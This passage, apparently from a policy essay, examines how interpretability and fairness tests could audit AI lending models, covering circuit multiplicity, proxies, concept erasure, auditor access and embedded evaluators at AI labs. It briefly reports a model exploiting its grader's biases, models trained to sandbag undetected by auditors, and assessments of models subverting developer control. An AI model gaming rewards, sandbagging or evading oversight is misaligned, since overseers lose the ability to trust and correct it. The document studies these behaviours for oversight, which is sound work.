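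A firm could misuse this search method. If the first path it found ran through an embarrassing feature, it could penalise that feature, search again and submit a different path that passed the same tests. An examiner who saw only the second path would have no reason to suspect that the firm had discarded another.

Yavuz found rival explanations even within small groups of neurons. The test questions had two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Patching 12 neurons with activations from the first step alone could make a model prefer "France" to "Paris". In 17 of the 28 cases where the patch changed the preferred answer, two smaller groups with no neuron in common could each do the same. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its original answer was low, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was high. Yavuz chose the cutoff between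 low and high confidence after seeing some of the results, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds for lending models, rival explanations will be most common for applicants near the pass mark, who are also likely to have the strongest case for a review.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how this would affect documents that firms submit to regulators. Mahale used the same task and model as Chen and colleagues, and turned each circuit into a statement for the technical documentation that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Mahale varied seven choices that any analyst has to make, using only settings from published software. Of the combinations tested, 7,561 produced a statement, and two picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement located the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers, and the next most common in its late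 layers.

Prescribing a method would leave much of the disagreement in place. Fixing the most influential setting, the measure of a circuit's performance, reduced disagreement only to 59%. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at which layers the statement named, 27% of pairs still disagreed. The circuits did agree more often than random ones of the same size, so they were not arbitrary. The study covers one small model and one task, so a lender's network might give more consistent results, but the lender would have to demonstrate that.

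### Tests that are too easy to pass

An analyst can also start with a proposed series of steps and look for it inside the network. Software learns to translate between the network's activations and the quantities in those steps, such as whether wages are irregular. The analyst then swaps the part of the activations matched to one quantity between two files and checks whether the output changes as the proposed steps imply.

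Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test becomes meaningless if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, because under fairly mild assumptions any proposed algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. In their experiments, flexible translations scored 100% even on language models with random weights.

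This can happen because the translation can perform the calculation that the analyst attributes to the network. A layer's activation may still contain every wage date in the file. A flexible translation can calculate from those dates whether the wages are irregular, then alter the activation to produce the predicted score. The test then succeeds even if the network never calculated irregularity.

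Restricting the translation to weighted sums avoids the problem, but the test may then miss steps that the network stores in another form. Some features are known not to be single directions. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose between the two risks. An examiner can at least ask how complicated the translation was and have the firm repeat the test on a scrambled copy of the network, which is the same control used to check a feature's label.

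Peer review does not reliably catch these problems. Lan and colleagues describe a dispute over small networks trained on group operations in algebra, such as working out which single reordering of five objects has the same effect as two reorderings in a row. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks represent each reordering as a matrix, a table of numbers, and multiply the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the networks instead sort the reorderings into families called cosets and use these to find the answer.

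Both peer-reviewed papers seemed credible, but they contradicted each other. In 2025, Wilson Wu and colleagues brought the two accounts into a common framework. Each turned out to be partly right, but the original experiments had used methods too different to compare their results directly. Resolving the disagreement took two years, even for tiny networks whose task has an exact mathematical definition. "Assesses the reliability of income" has no such definition, so two experts who disagreed about a lender's network would have even less basis for settling the matter.

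### From irregular wages to the refusal

Suppose Marlow tells an examiner that the applicant's wage dates activate an "irregular wages" feature in the transaction network. This activates an "unstable income" feature in the scorer, which lowers the score. Marlow could support the claim with three experiments:

1. It moves the wages to the same day each month. The "irregular wages" feature falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the score rises from 570 to 588.
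2. It restores the original file and sets only the "irregular wages" feature to 0.1. The score rises to 582, so 12 of the 18 points pass through this feature.
3. It again sets "irregular wages" to 0.1, but holds "unstable income" at its original value. The score rises only to 573, so 9 of the 12 points also pass through "unstable income".

If random changes of the same size barely move the score, that is good evidence that the path exists. The path accounts for 9 of the 18 points this applicant lost because of irregular wages, and for less than a third of the 30 points by which they fell short. Irregular wages lowered the score by the other 9 points through paths that Marlow has not identified.

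The path also starts after the network has recognised that wages are irregular, which is one of the most interesting steps. To recognise this, the network has to compare the dates of several payments, and in a model built like a language model that comparison probably depends on attention. An attribution graph would then show that the feature was active but not how the network made the comparison. The path also does not show whether irregular wages should count against anyone.

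Marlow cannot simply reuse the diagram for the next applicant, because detailed circuits can differ greatly between examples of the same task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for a thousand examples of each of six tasks in five language models. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example. When the researchers used much larger components, such as whole layers of neurons, the shared components typically made up 89%. But with one of their two methods, removing a task's own circuit at this coarser level did hardly more damage than removing another task's circuit, so these circuits were not very specific to the task.

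Features can have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Twelve applicants with irregular wages might likewise activate different features, such as one for seasonal work and another for late payment by an employer. If Marlow wants to claim that its path is typical, it should repeat the three experiments on a random sample of applicants with irregular wages and report how often they succeed.

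### Where a partial account is enough

Many researchers would reply that an explanation can be useful without being unique or complete. Méloux and colleagues themselves set out the pragmatic view that an explanation may be good enough if it helps people predict or control what a model does. Chen and colleagues still regard each circuit they found as meaningful, as one valid mechanism among many.

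The best example is a language model that had learned to give answers that would score well with the system grading it during training, including answers that catered to the system's known biases. One bias was toward recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate was unsuitable. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for these biases were active whenever the model was talking to a user, even if none of the biases was relevant. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the attribution graph, the path from these features to the answer was weaker than several others, but when the researchers suppressed the features, the answer changed to "vegetables".

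The graph was incomplete, and another analyst might have drawn a different one. The experiment still showed that the features influenced the answer, because one working path is enough to show influence. This case was easier than most because the researchers already knew about the quirks. They also warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so failing to find one would be only weak reassurance.

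A lender could use a partial path in the same way to find a fault. Marlow might discover that its "regular salary" feature stops responding when an employer changes its name on bank statements. Marlow could then correct the fault, rescore the affected files and confirm that the scores improve. The correction would help those applicants just as much if a second circuit could also have explained the errors.

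A regulator can therefore accept a claim about how the model reached a particular decision if interventions in the original model support it and the unexplained share of the effect is reported. Marlow's claim might read: "Irregular wage dates lowered this score by 18 points. Nine of those points passed through two features that we have named and tested. We cannot describe the route of the other nine." Another team can repeat the experiments and check each number.

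A regulator should refuse a diagram that a firm offers as the full logic of its model, even if experiments support every arrow. A firm might submit one as "the procedure and principles actually applied" under the mechanism reading of European law. But the arrows show only what the analyst found for the files tested, and another competent analyst could produce a different diagram that passes the same tests. If a firm insists that its diagram is complete, the examiner can have the firm switch off every part of the model outside the diagram and rescore a random sample of refused and approved applicants. Any decision that changes depended on something the diagram left out.

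## Testing a claim that a protected characteristic is not used

An incomplete circuit diagram can still show one real path to a decision. But if Marlow states that its model does not use ethnic origin, one overlooked path that uses it makes the statement false.

The GDPR and American credit law both restrict decisions based on protected characteristics, so firms have a reason to claim that their models don't use them. Even after the April 2026 change to Regulation B, a lender accused of deliberately using a proxy would want to reply that its model contains no proxy.

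The statement is also ambiguous. Marlow could mean that no input gives the applicant's ethnic origin, that neither network forms an internal stand-in for it, or that ethnic origin makes no difference to the result. An examiner should have Marlow specify which it means before looking at any evidence. Otherwise Marlow could prove only the first, which is easy, and let the reader assume the other two.

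### Deleting the field

A lender cannot show that its model is unable to use ethnic origin just by pointing out that the application form does not ask for it, because other inputs can reveal it. Suppose 30% of Marlow's customers belong to a minority, and 60% of them use a certain money-transfer shop, compared with 5% of other customers. A customer who uses the shop then has an 84% chance of belonging to the minority. If half of the minority but only 5% of other customers also buy from a certain grocer, and the two habits are unrelated within each group, a customer who does both has a 98% chance. Payments to a clinic can also reveal an illness. A network can learn to combine such signs during training if that improves its predictions.

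Superposition helps to hide this problem, though it does not cause it. The stand-in could be a direction that involves all 64 numbers in Marlow's summary, so no single number would look like ethnic origin.

### Searching a dictionary

When a model's features are superposed, a firm cannot safely conclude that the model does not represent race just because a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has no entry for it. These dictionaries often lack rare concepts or divide one concept among several entries.

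Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found this problem in a lending task. Both work at the Bank of England, though the views in the paper are their own. They had Gemma-3-12B, an open language model from Google, approve or refuse pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, with one name typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. They averaged the difference in the model's activations across the pairs to get a direction for race. When they added a large multiple of this direction in the middle layers, nearly all the approvals they tested for White-associated names turned into refusals.

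The researchers then searched dictionaries of about 16,000 entries at four layers for entries that responded differently to the two groups. None of the entries they found was recognisably connected with race. They suggest that the information about race is spread across many entries, or that the dictionaries were too small. Either way, an auditor who relied on these dictionaries would have missed information that could reverse decisions.

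### Reading the characteristic with a probe

Suppose instead that a probe can predict ethnic origin from Marlow's activations. This does not show that the score depends on ethnic origin. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) studied parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in an older language model called BERT. Probes read the part of speech best from the earlier layers, but removing it damaged the model's predictions most in layer 11, near the end. A concept can therefore be easy to read where it has little effect on the output.

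Interference from a neighbouring feature can also make a probe's results misleading, as in the pentagon. If that feature represents sending money abroad, a probe could predict ethnic origin fairly well even in a network that has no feature for ethnic origin.

A failed probe proves just as little. Suppose one number in an activation, x, is 1 for half of the women, −1 for the other half and 0 for every man. The average is 0 for both sexes, so a linear probe trained on x learns to ignore it and makes the same prediction for everyone. But the network's next layer can recover each person's sex with only two neurons. One computes ReLU(x), the other ReLU(−x), and their sum is 1 for every woman and 0 for every man. This invented example fits Garg and colleagues' proof that weighted sums can miss stored features.

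A more flexible probe would detect this pattern. But like the overly flexible translations in tests of circuits, it might do the computation itself, inferring ethnic origin from traces of the raw transactions.

### Changing one thing in the file

The most direct test is to score two files that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's first name. If the model always gives the same answer to the same file, and the two decisions differ, the name caused the difference. Superposition does not interfere with this or other tests of inputs and outputs.

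In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used this method on language models that screen job applicants. They took about 110 real résumés from IT workers and varied the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Each model decided whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias, from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of fairness principles.

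With short prompts like those in earlier studies, the four open models' interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by no more than about two percentage points. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps then reached 12 points on average across the four warnings, and up to 15 with particular warnings. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11. Three leading commercial models of the time showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta.

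Every gap favoured Black over White candidates or women over men. Deleting the diversity language from Meta's text made little difference, although the researchers had suspected it of causing the gaps. The gaps were also hard to predict. In the commercial models, asking for brief reasoning before the answer removed the racial gap, and adding the instruction about the top 10% brought it back. Testing a language model with one prompt therefore doesn't establish whether it will show a gap when a firm deploys it with another.

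Removing the names did not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. These colleges differ in more than the race of their students, so this test alone does not prove that the models inferred candidates' race.

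The researchers searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model cited race or gender. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, in a setting where its interview rate was 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates. On 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either. For one résumé with a military background, the model accepted "Tamika Williams", citing transferable skills, but counted the same background against "Todd Baker".

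The study covered only two races and two genders, and it mostly left out detailed job descriptions. Its figures describe models that newer ones have replaced. It still gives clear reason not to accept a test on simple prompts that finds no bias, or written reasons that show none, as proof that a model ignores race.

### How much 3,000 clean pairs prove

Suppose Marlow tests 3,000 pairs and no decision changes. If the true rate of changed decisions is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent pairs is

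(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true rate of changed decisions were about 0.1%, the chance of finding none in 3,000 pairs would be 5%. Finding none therefore lets Marlow be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 changed decisions in a million applications. To lower the limit to 10 in a million, Marlow would need about 300,000 pairs with no changed decisions.

The pairs also have to be independent. If Marlow combines 15 names with 200 files, it has 3,000 pairs but has tested only 15 names. A model may react to some names and not others, so a clean result for 15 randomly chosen names is compatible with a reaction to as many as 18% of similar names.

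The outcome also depends on which files Marlow tests. If a name lowers a score by 20 points, it will not change the decision for anyone who scores above 620, so a test on 3,000 strong applicants would show no changed decisions. Marlow should include many files near its pass mark of 600 and compare scores as well as decisions.

The mortgage experiment by Tripathy and Buckmann shows that a small gap between groups does not mean the name had no effect. In 1,500 pairs, the model approved 12 applicants only under the White-associated name and 10 only under the Black-associated name, so the approval rates differed by 0.13 percentage points. McNemar's test, which compares the 12 with the 10, gave no sign that the model favoured either group. The 95% range for the gap runs from about 0.5 points in favour of Black-associated names to about 0.75 points in favour of White-associated names.

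The researchers conclude that the model does not use demographic information in its decisions, but their data do not support a claim that strong. Changing the name changed the decision in 22 pairs, or 1.5%. Each of these pairs contradicts the claim that names never matter, even though the changes nearly cancel out. The cause may not be race, since any change of name might alter the decision in a borderline case. A tester can check this by swapping two names typical of the same group and counting how many decisions change.

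Changing first names provides no evidence about whether the network derives a stand-in for ethnic origin from transactions, however many pairs Marlow runs. Marlow could also replace payments to one grocer with payments to another, but it can test only the signs that somebody has thought of. A statement it could defend might read: "We changed the first name in 3,000 randomly chosen files, using 3,000 different pairs of names. No decision changed and no score moved by more than two points. We did not test whether transactions reveal ethnic origin."

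### Comparing results between groups

Comparing real applicants can reveal the effect of a proxy that nobody suspected. Lenders often divide one group's approval rate by another's, so rates of 40% and 50% give a ratio of 0.8. But the ratio cannot show whether the model uses ethnic origin, because the groups may differ in income or payment history.

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, made a more informative comparison using 79,251 personal loans from an American online platform whose model had no fields for race or sex. If a lender estimates risk accurately and sets interest rates to match, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women earned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%.

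The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs. It underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women. This suggests that women paid more than their risk justified, although the model had no field for sex.

A model can make this kind of error because it does not use sex. Suppose equal numbers of women and men have a certain credit file, and 4% of the women and 8% of the men default. A model that cannot tell the women from the men will predict 6% for everyone, which is too high for the women. As Coots and colleagues point out, adding race and sex to the model would correct such errors but would violate fair lending law. A gap between groups therefore does not prove that a model uses a characteristic. A model could also use a characteristic through two proxies whose effects cancel out, leaving no gap.

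Another common test uses regression to check whether sex still predicts a loan's price after accounting for the other information about the borrower. If the model has no field for sex and the analyst accounts fully for every input, sex will no longer predict the price, because the inputs determine it. This would be true even if the network had formed an internal stand-in for sex.

### Removing a concept from activations

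If Marlow could remove ethnic origin from its model's activations, it could check whether the scores change. It could also keep the edit and make its claim about the edited model. The best-understood tool for this is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). It edits the activations so that their average is the same in every group, with the smallest average squared change possible for an edit of its type.

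Belrose and colleagues proved that, after the edit, no linear classifier can predict a person's group with a lower average loss than a classifier that gives everyone the same prediction. This holds for every convex loss, including the standard error measures used to train linear classifiers.

LEACE guarantees only that linear classifiers cannot recover the characteristic. If a number is 1 or −1 equally often for women and always 0 for men, LEACE would not change it, because its average is 0 for both sexes. The network's later layers could still use that number to distinguish women from men. Belrose and colleagues suspect that nobody can hide a concept from every classifier without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

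The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the edit. On those data, a linear probe trained in the usual way must perform at chance, so that result proves nothing, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains. Running a probe on new applicants' data provides some evidence, but only about what that probe can detect.

Even a linear reader may recover the concept among people with the same outcome after an edit equalises the groups' average readings. Suppose 80% of group A and 50% of group B repay their loans, and a reading is 10 for people who will repay and 0 for people who won't, whatever their group. The average reading is 8 for group A and 5 for group B. The edit must lower group A's readings by 3 points relative to group B's to equalise the averages while keeping the 10-point difference that predicts repayment. Among people who will repay, a lower reading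 now identifies group A, which it did not do before.

He and colleagues proved that some such leak is unavoidable if the characteristic and the outcome are statistically related and the edited activations still predict the outcome linearly. They tested this on chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, with a collapsed lung as the outcome and a chest tube as the characteristic to hide. After LEACE, classifiers that saw only the edited activations were worse at detecting tubes than guessing from the diagnosis, which might be mistaken for success. But among patients with the same diagnosis, classifiers could still detect the tubes.

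Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, then had a classifier predict each person's profession. Within a profession, the typical gap between how often the classifier was right for men and for women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158. A lender that retrains its scorer after such an edit should therefore repeat every test.

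Karvonen and Marks used a simpler edit on the four open models in their hiring study. From a separate set of invented scenarios, they calculated the average difference in activations between Black and White people, and between men and women. Each difference gave a direction u, of length 1. They then changed every activation v, at every layer and word, to

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the reading along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average readings. If one group averages 3 and the other 1, b is 2, and every candidate's reading is 2 after the edit.

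The edit usually reduced the gaps to below 1 point, and always to below 2.5. It also reduced the gap between colleges, although the researchers had not used college names to find the direction for race. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the colleges and used it, but much weaker evidence that the edited models ignore race, since small gaps remained.

The edit also had side effects. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate in the realistic setting rose 13.5 points, from 53.5% to 67.0%, which the researchers attribute mainly to the correction of bias. But closing even a 15-point gap between two equally large groups by raising one to the other's level would add only 7.5 points to the overall rate. The edit probably changed something else too, as we would expect with superposition.

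### Intervening in models that judge loans

*Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (Golgoon, Filom and Kannan, 2024) is an early attempt to apply circuit methods to fair lending. The researchers, from the card company Discover, gave GPT-2 Small eight complaints, such as one from a customer refused a higher credit limit because she was a single mother, and asked whether each described a violation. On average, the model gave "Yes" about 2.3 times the probability of "No", but "Yes" was the right answer for every complaint, so a model that always answered "Yes" would have done as well.

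The researchers then patched activations between stories about a man and a woman with unequal loans and similar stories about two men. Five of the model's attention components, called heads, had a large effect on the answer. But the model barely preferred the right answer on the four stories about a man and a woman. The study also tests only whether a model recognises a description of discrimination, not whether the model itself discriminates.

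Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested the lending decision itself. They gave loan applications that differed only in the applicant's stated race to open models from 2024. One model from the French company Mistral set higher interest rates for Black applicants, especially at credit scores below 600. Shifting the models' activations to counteract race reduced the gap in loan terms by a third on average and by up to 70%, which supports a claim that the models use race. The remaining gap could mean that the models also represent race in other ways, or that the shift was too weak.

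Tripathy and Buckmann's intervention had larger effects, but they differed between the two groups. In Gemma-3, pushing approved applicants with White-associated names towards the Black average caused refusals, but pushing refused applicants with Black-associated names towards the White average rarely caused approvals. In another open model, Qwen2.5-14B, the intervention worked best on applicants with Black-associated names. The researchers argue that testing outputs is not enough, because a model can suppress information about race without removing it.

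The warning is sensible, but the intervention was far stronger than anything a real name produces. The average difference between the two groups was about 1% of the size of an activation, and the researchers multiplied it by up to 40. Directions from pairs of names within one racial group had much less effect, but those directions were also shorter, which could explain part of the difference. The 22 changed decisions are better evidence of how the model handled ordinary applications, since the experiment shows what it could do with the information.

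To test whether the model currently uses ethnic origin, Marlow should swap the readings along the ethnic-origin direction between the two files in a matched pair, which keeps the change within its normal range. It should then compare the effect on the score with that of the same swap along random directions. If only the ethnic-origin swap changes the score, that is strong evidence against the claim that the characteristic is not used. If the score does not change, Marlow has ruled out an effect only for that direction, at that layer, on those files.

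### The data these tests need

Matched pairs can use invented names, but the other tests usually require knowing which group real people belong to. US law generally bars lenders from collecting this information for personal loans, so the platform that Coots and colleagues audited estimated race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names. Errors in these estimates can hide a real difference between groups or create a false one.

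The EU's GDPR puts data on ethnic origin and health in a special category that firms may process only under narrow exceptions. Sex and age are not in this category. The AI Act's exception for testing for bias covered only providers of high-risk systems until Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 widened it. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

As the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new Article 4a of the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process special-category data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and extends this permission to providers and deployers of other systems and models. A bank that uses another company's high-risk credit model should check the wording on deployers before relying on Article 4a. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI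 Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 2(7) now lists Article 4a as an exception to the principle that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected.

Under the safeguards, a firm must first consider whether synthetic or anonymised data would be enough, which favours testing with matched pairs that use invented names. Marlow could reply that invented names cannot reveal a proxy in real transactions. In a January 2026 opinion described by the National Law Review, Europe's data protection authorities wanted such processing to stay strictly necessary and clearly limited, so Marlow should expect to justify each test separately.

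A firm must also restrict access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. An examiner may be unable to repeat the tests after the deletion, so the firm and the examiner should agree in advance on when the examiner will run them and which results the firm will keep.

Article 4a permits these tests, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it does not require anyone to look for bias. A lender may therefore have no data on its applicants' ethnic origin and no evidence about proxies for it in their transactions. In that case, an examiner should reject any statement that the lender's model does not use ethnic origin, and accept only a description of the pairs the lender tested.

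## Who should run the tests, and with what access

Marlow could run every test described so far and send the results to its regulator, but it would be assessing its own work. Somebody outside the company has to repeat at least some of the tests. What that outsider can establish depends on what Marlow lets them see and change.

### Four levels of access

An auditor with access only to outputs can submit files and see whether the system approves or refuses each one. Suppose the pass mark is 600, and Marlow's applicant would score 588 with regular wages, 576 without the gambling payments and 604 with both changes. If the auditor tests each change alone, the system refuses both times, and the auditor may conclude that neither matters. Access to the scores would let the auditor measure the effect of each change separately.

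Logs are Marlow's records of past decisions, including the file, the score, the model version and the notice it sent. They let an auditor check that the system under test is the one that refused people. Rescoring this applicant's logged file should again give 570. A different score means that the file or one of the networks has changed, unless the system has a random element, as many language models do.

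| Access | What the auditor can do | Claims the auditor can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Alter files and see the decisions | Change in result | The size of each effect, and whether this system made the past decisions |
| Scores and logs | Measure each change, rescore old files, compare groups | Data used, main reasons drawn from inputs, and how much those reasons leave out | Concepts that the network forms internally |
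| Weights and activations | Train probes, intervene, scramble the network as a control | Presence, and particular steps of a mechanism | How the network came to learn a concept |
| Training data and code | Retrain from a new random start, trace a proxy to its source | Whether a refusal depended on the luck of one training run | A complete list of features |

An auditor can have one of these levels of access without the others. Someone with the weights but no logs could study the network in detail without knowing whether Marlow ever used it to refuse anybody. Even an auditor with all four levels cannot confirm a broad claim that something is absent, only that particular tests did not find it.

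Access to a model's internals can reveal things that its outputs don't. In their mortgage experiment, Tripathy and Buckmann found a direction for race in the model, though approval rates alone showed no sign of it.

Researchers also study auditing by hiding something in a model and having another team look for it. Lan and colleagues cite *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, as an example of interpretability applied to auditing. In December 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, published the results of a game in which one team trained some of five models to underperform on purpose. The other team could not reliably identify these models, even with access to the models' internals. Further training on correct answers later brought out the hidden ability, though it sometimes improved the other models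 too. An auditor may therefore need permission to retrain a copy of a model as well as to examine its internals.

### Powers that regulators already have

A European data protection authority can use Article 58(1) of the GDPR to order a firm such as Marlow to provide any information it requires, carry out audits, and enter premises and use data-processing equipment, subject to national procedure. These powers extend to processors, the companies that handle personal data on a firm's behalf. A firm that refuses access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 58 does not mention weights or activations, but an authority has a good case for demanding them if it can explain why scores and logs are not enough. Marlow could not refuse on trade secret grounds, because the Court of Justice expects firms to show material they claim is a trade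 secret to the authority or court.

The AI Act gives separate powers to market surveillance authorities, which check products that are already on sale or in use. For a bank's credit model, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. Under Article 74 of the Act as passed in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system must give the authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data. The authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has found that tests based on the data and documentation are insufficient.

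Lenders and authorities could dispute whether source code includes a network's weights. Annex VII of the Act lets the bodies that certify certain systems request the trained model and its relevant parameters, but credit models do not go through that procedure. A lender could argue that source code excludes weights, because legislators named parameters where they meant to include them. The authority could reply that Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, already entitles it to technical information and embedded software. An authority should settle its position before the duties for high-risk credit systems begin in December 2027.

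Bank examiners have the broadest access in practice. US federal examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs without first suspecting a violation. Under the Bank Service Company Act, they can also examine work that a bank has contracted out as if the bank had done it itself. The ECB can inspect the large banks it supervises and demand information from the companies to which they outsource. But examiners mainly check whether a bank is sound, and they may never examine a lender that is not a bank.

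### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Legal powers are of little use without people who can interpret what the firm hands over. Two AI companies have recently let outside specialists work on their premises. These specialists mostly look for dangerous behaviour rather than the reasons behind decisions, but the arrangements still offer some lessons about access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic likens the team to bank examiners who work inside a bank. The six evaluators use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic cannot veto their reports,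 though it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative for their conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they cannot check the conclusions.

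On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Their terms differ considerably:

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months on whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
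| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyses models' internals to monitor and debug training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

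OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) don't let it do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire's project is the only one of the four built around interpretability, so the assessor best placed to examine a model's internals is the one that reports mostly to OpenAI.

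OpenAI's chief executive promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

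Apollo also considers its access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December. Researchers at Nightingale fear Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result.

### What would carry over to a lender

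A regulator would do best to start from the firm's own claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that assessors try to verify or falsify them, as auditors do in other industries. Marlow could state in writing that payments to money-transfer shops never lower a score by more than two points, and an auditor could look for a file that disproves it.

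Auditors of lenders should also publish what access they were refused, so that regulators know which power to use next. Transluce will do this for OpenAI, reporting which additional access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. An auditor of a lender might write, "We asked for activations from the transaction network. Marlow refused, so we cannot assess whether the network represents ethnic origin."

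Interviews with staff are also useful. Von Arx says that employees help assessors find their blind spots. A Marlow engineer, for example, might mention that the team sending out notices still uses last year's attribution software, which no test of the current model would reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about AI companies, where many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. METR had already tried assessing whole companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

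Other terms of OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce should not carry over. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant further access, but a firm under investigation should have neither power. Transluce's unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Unredacted findings about a lender should go to the regulator, even if the public version omits some of them.

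Delay before publication is also harder to justify. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit. But if an auditor finds that Marlow has sent people false reasons, every week of delay makes it harder for those people to dispute their refusals.

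### Choices to fix before the results

A firm that chooses the explanation method can choose one that makes its model look good. Marlow should therefore file its method, software version, baseline, groups of transactions and the result that would count as failure with the regulator before any testing starts. The auditor should draw the test files at random only after this filing, so that Marlow cannot tune its method to them.

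The auditor also has to see the analyses Marlow abandoned. Suppose a worthless test has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck. If Marlow runs 20 independent versions, the chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A report containing only that version would look like good evidence.

Many methods involve random choices, such as the starting weights of a sparse autoencoder or the files that an attribution tool samples, and a number called the seed determines them. The auditor should repeat the analysis with seeds that Marlow did not choose and report the whole range of results. Compared with applicants who barely passed, Marlow's applicant lost 15 points for missed payments and 25 for utilisation. If the figure for missed payments stays between 14 and 16 across repeat runs, the order of the two reasons is reliable, but a range of 5 to 30 would mean that missed payments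 might matter more than utilisation.

The auditor also needs null baselines, such as a scrambled network, to see what a method reports when there is nothing to find. For a probe, it is often better to shuffle the labels, so that each applicant gets another person's ethnic origin. If the probe fits the shuffled labels almost as well as the real ones, it is memorising applicants, and its success on those files is not evidence that the network represents ethnic origin.

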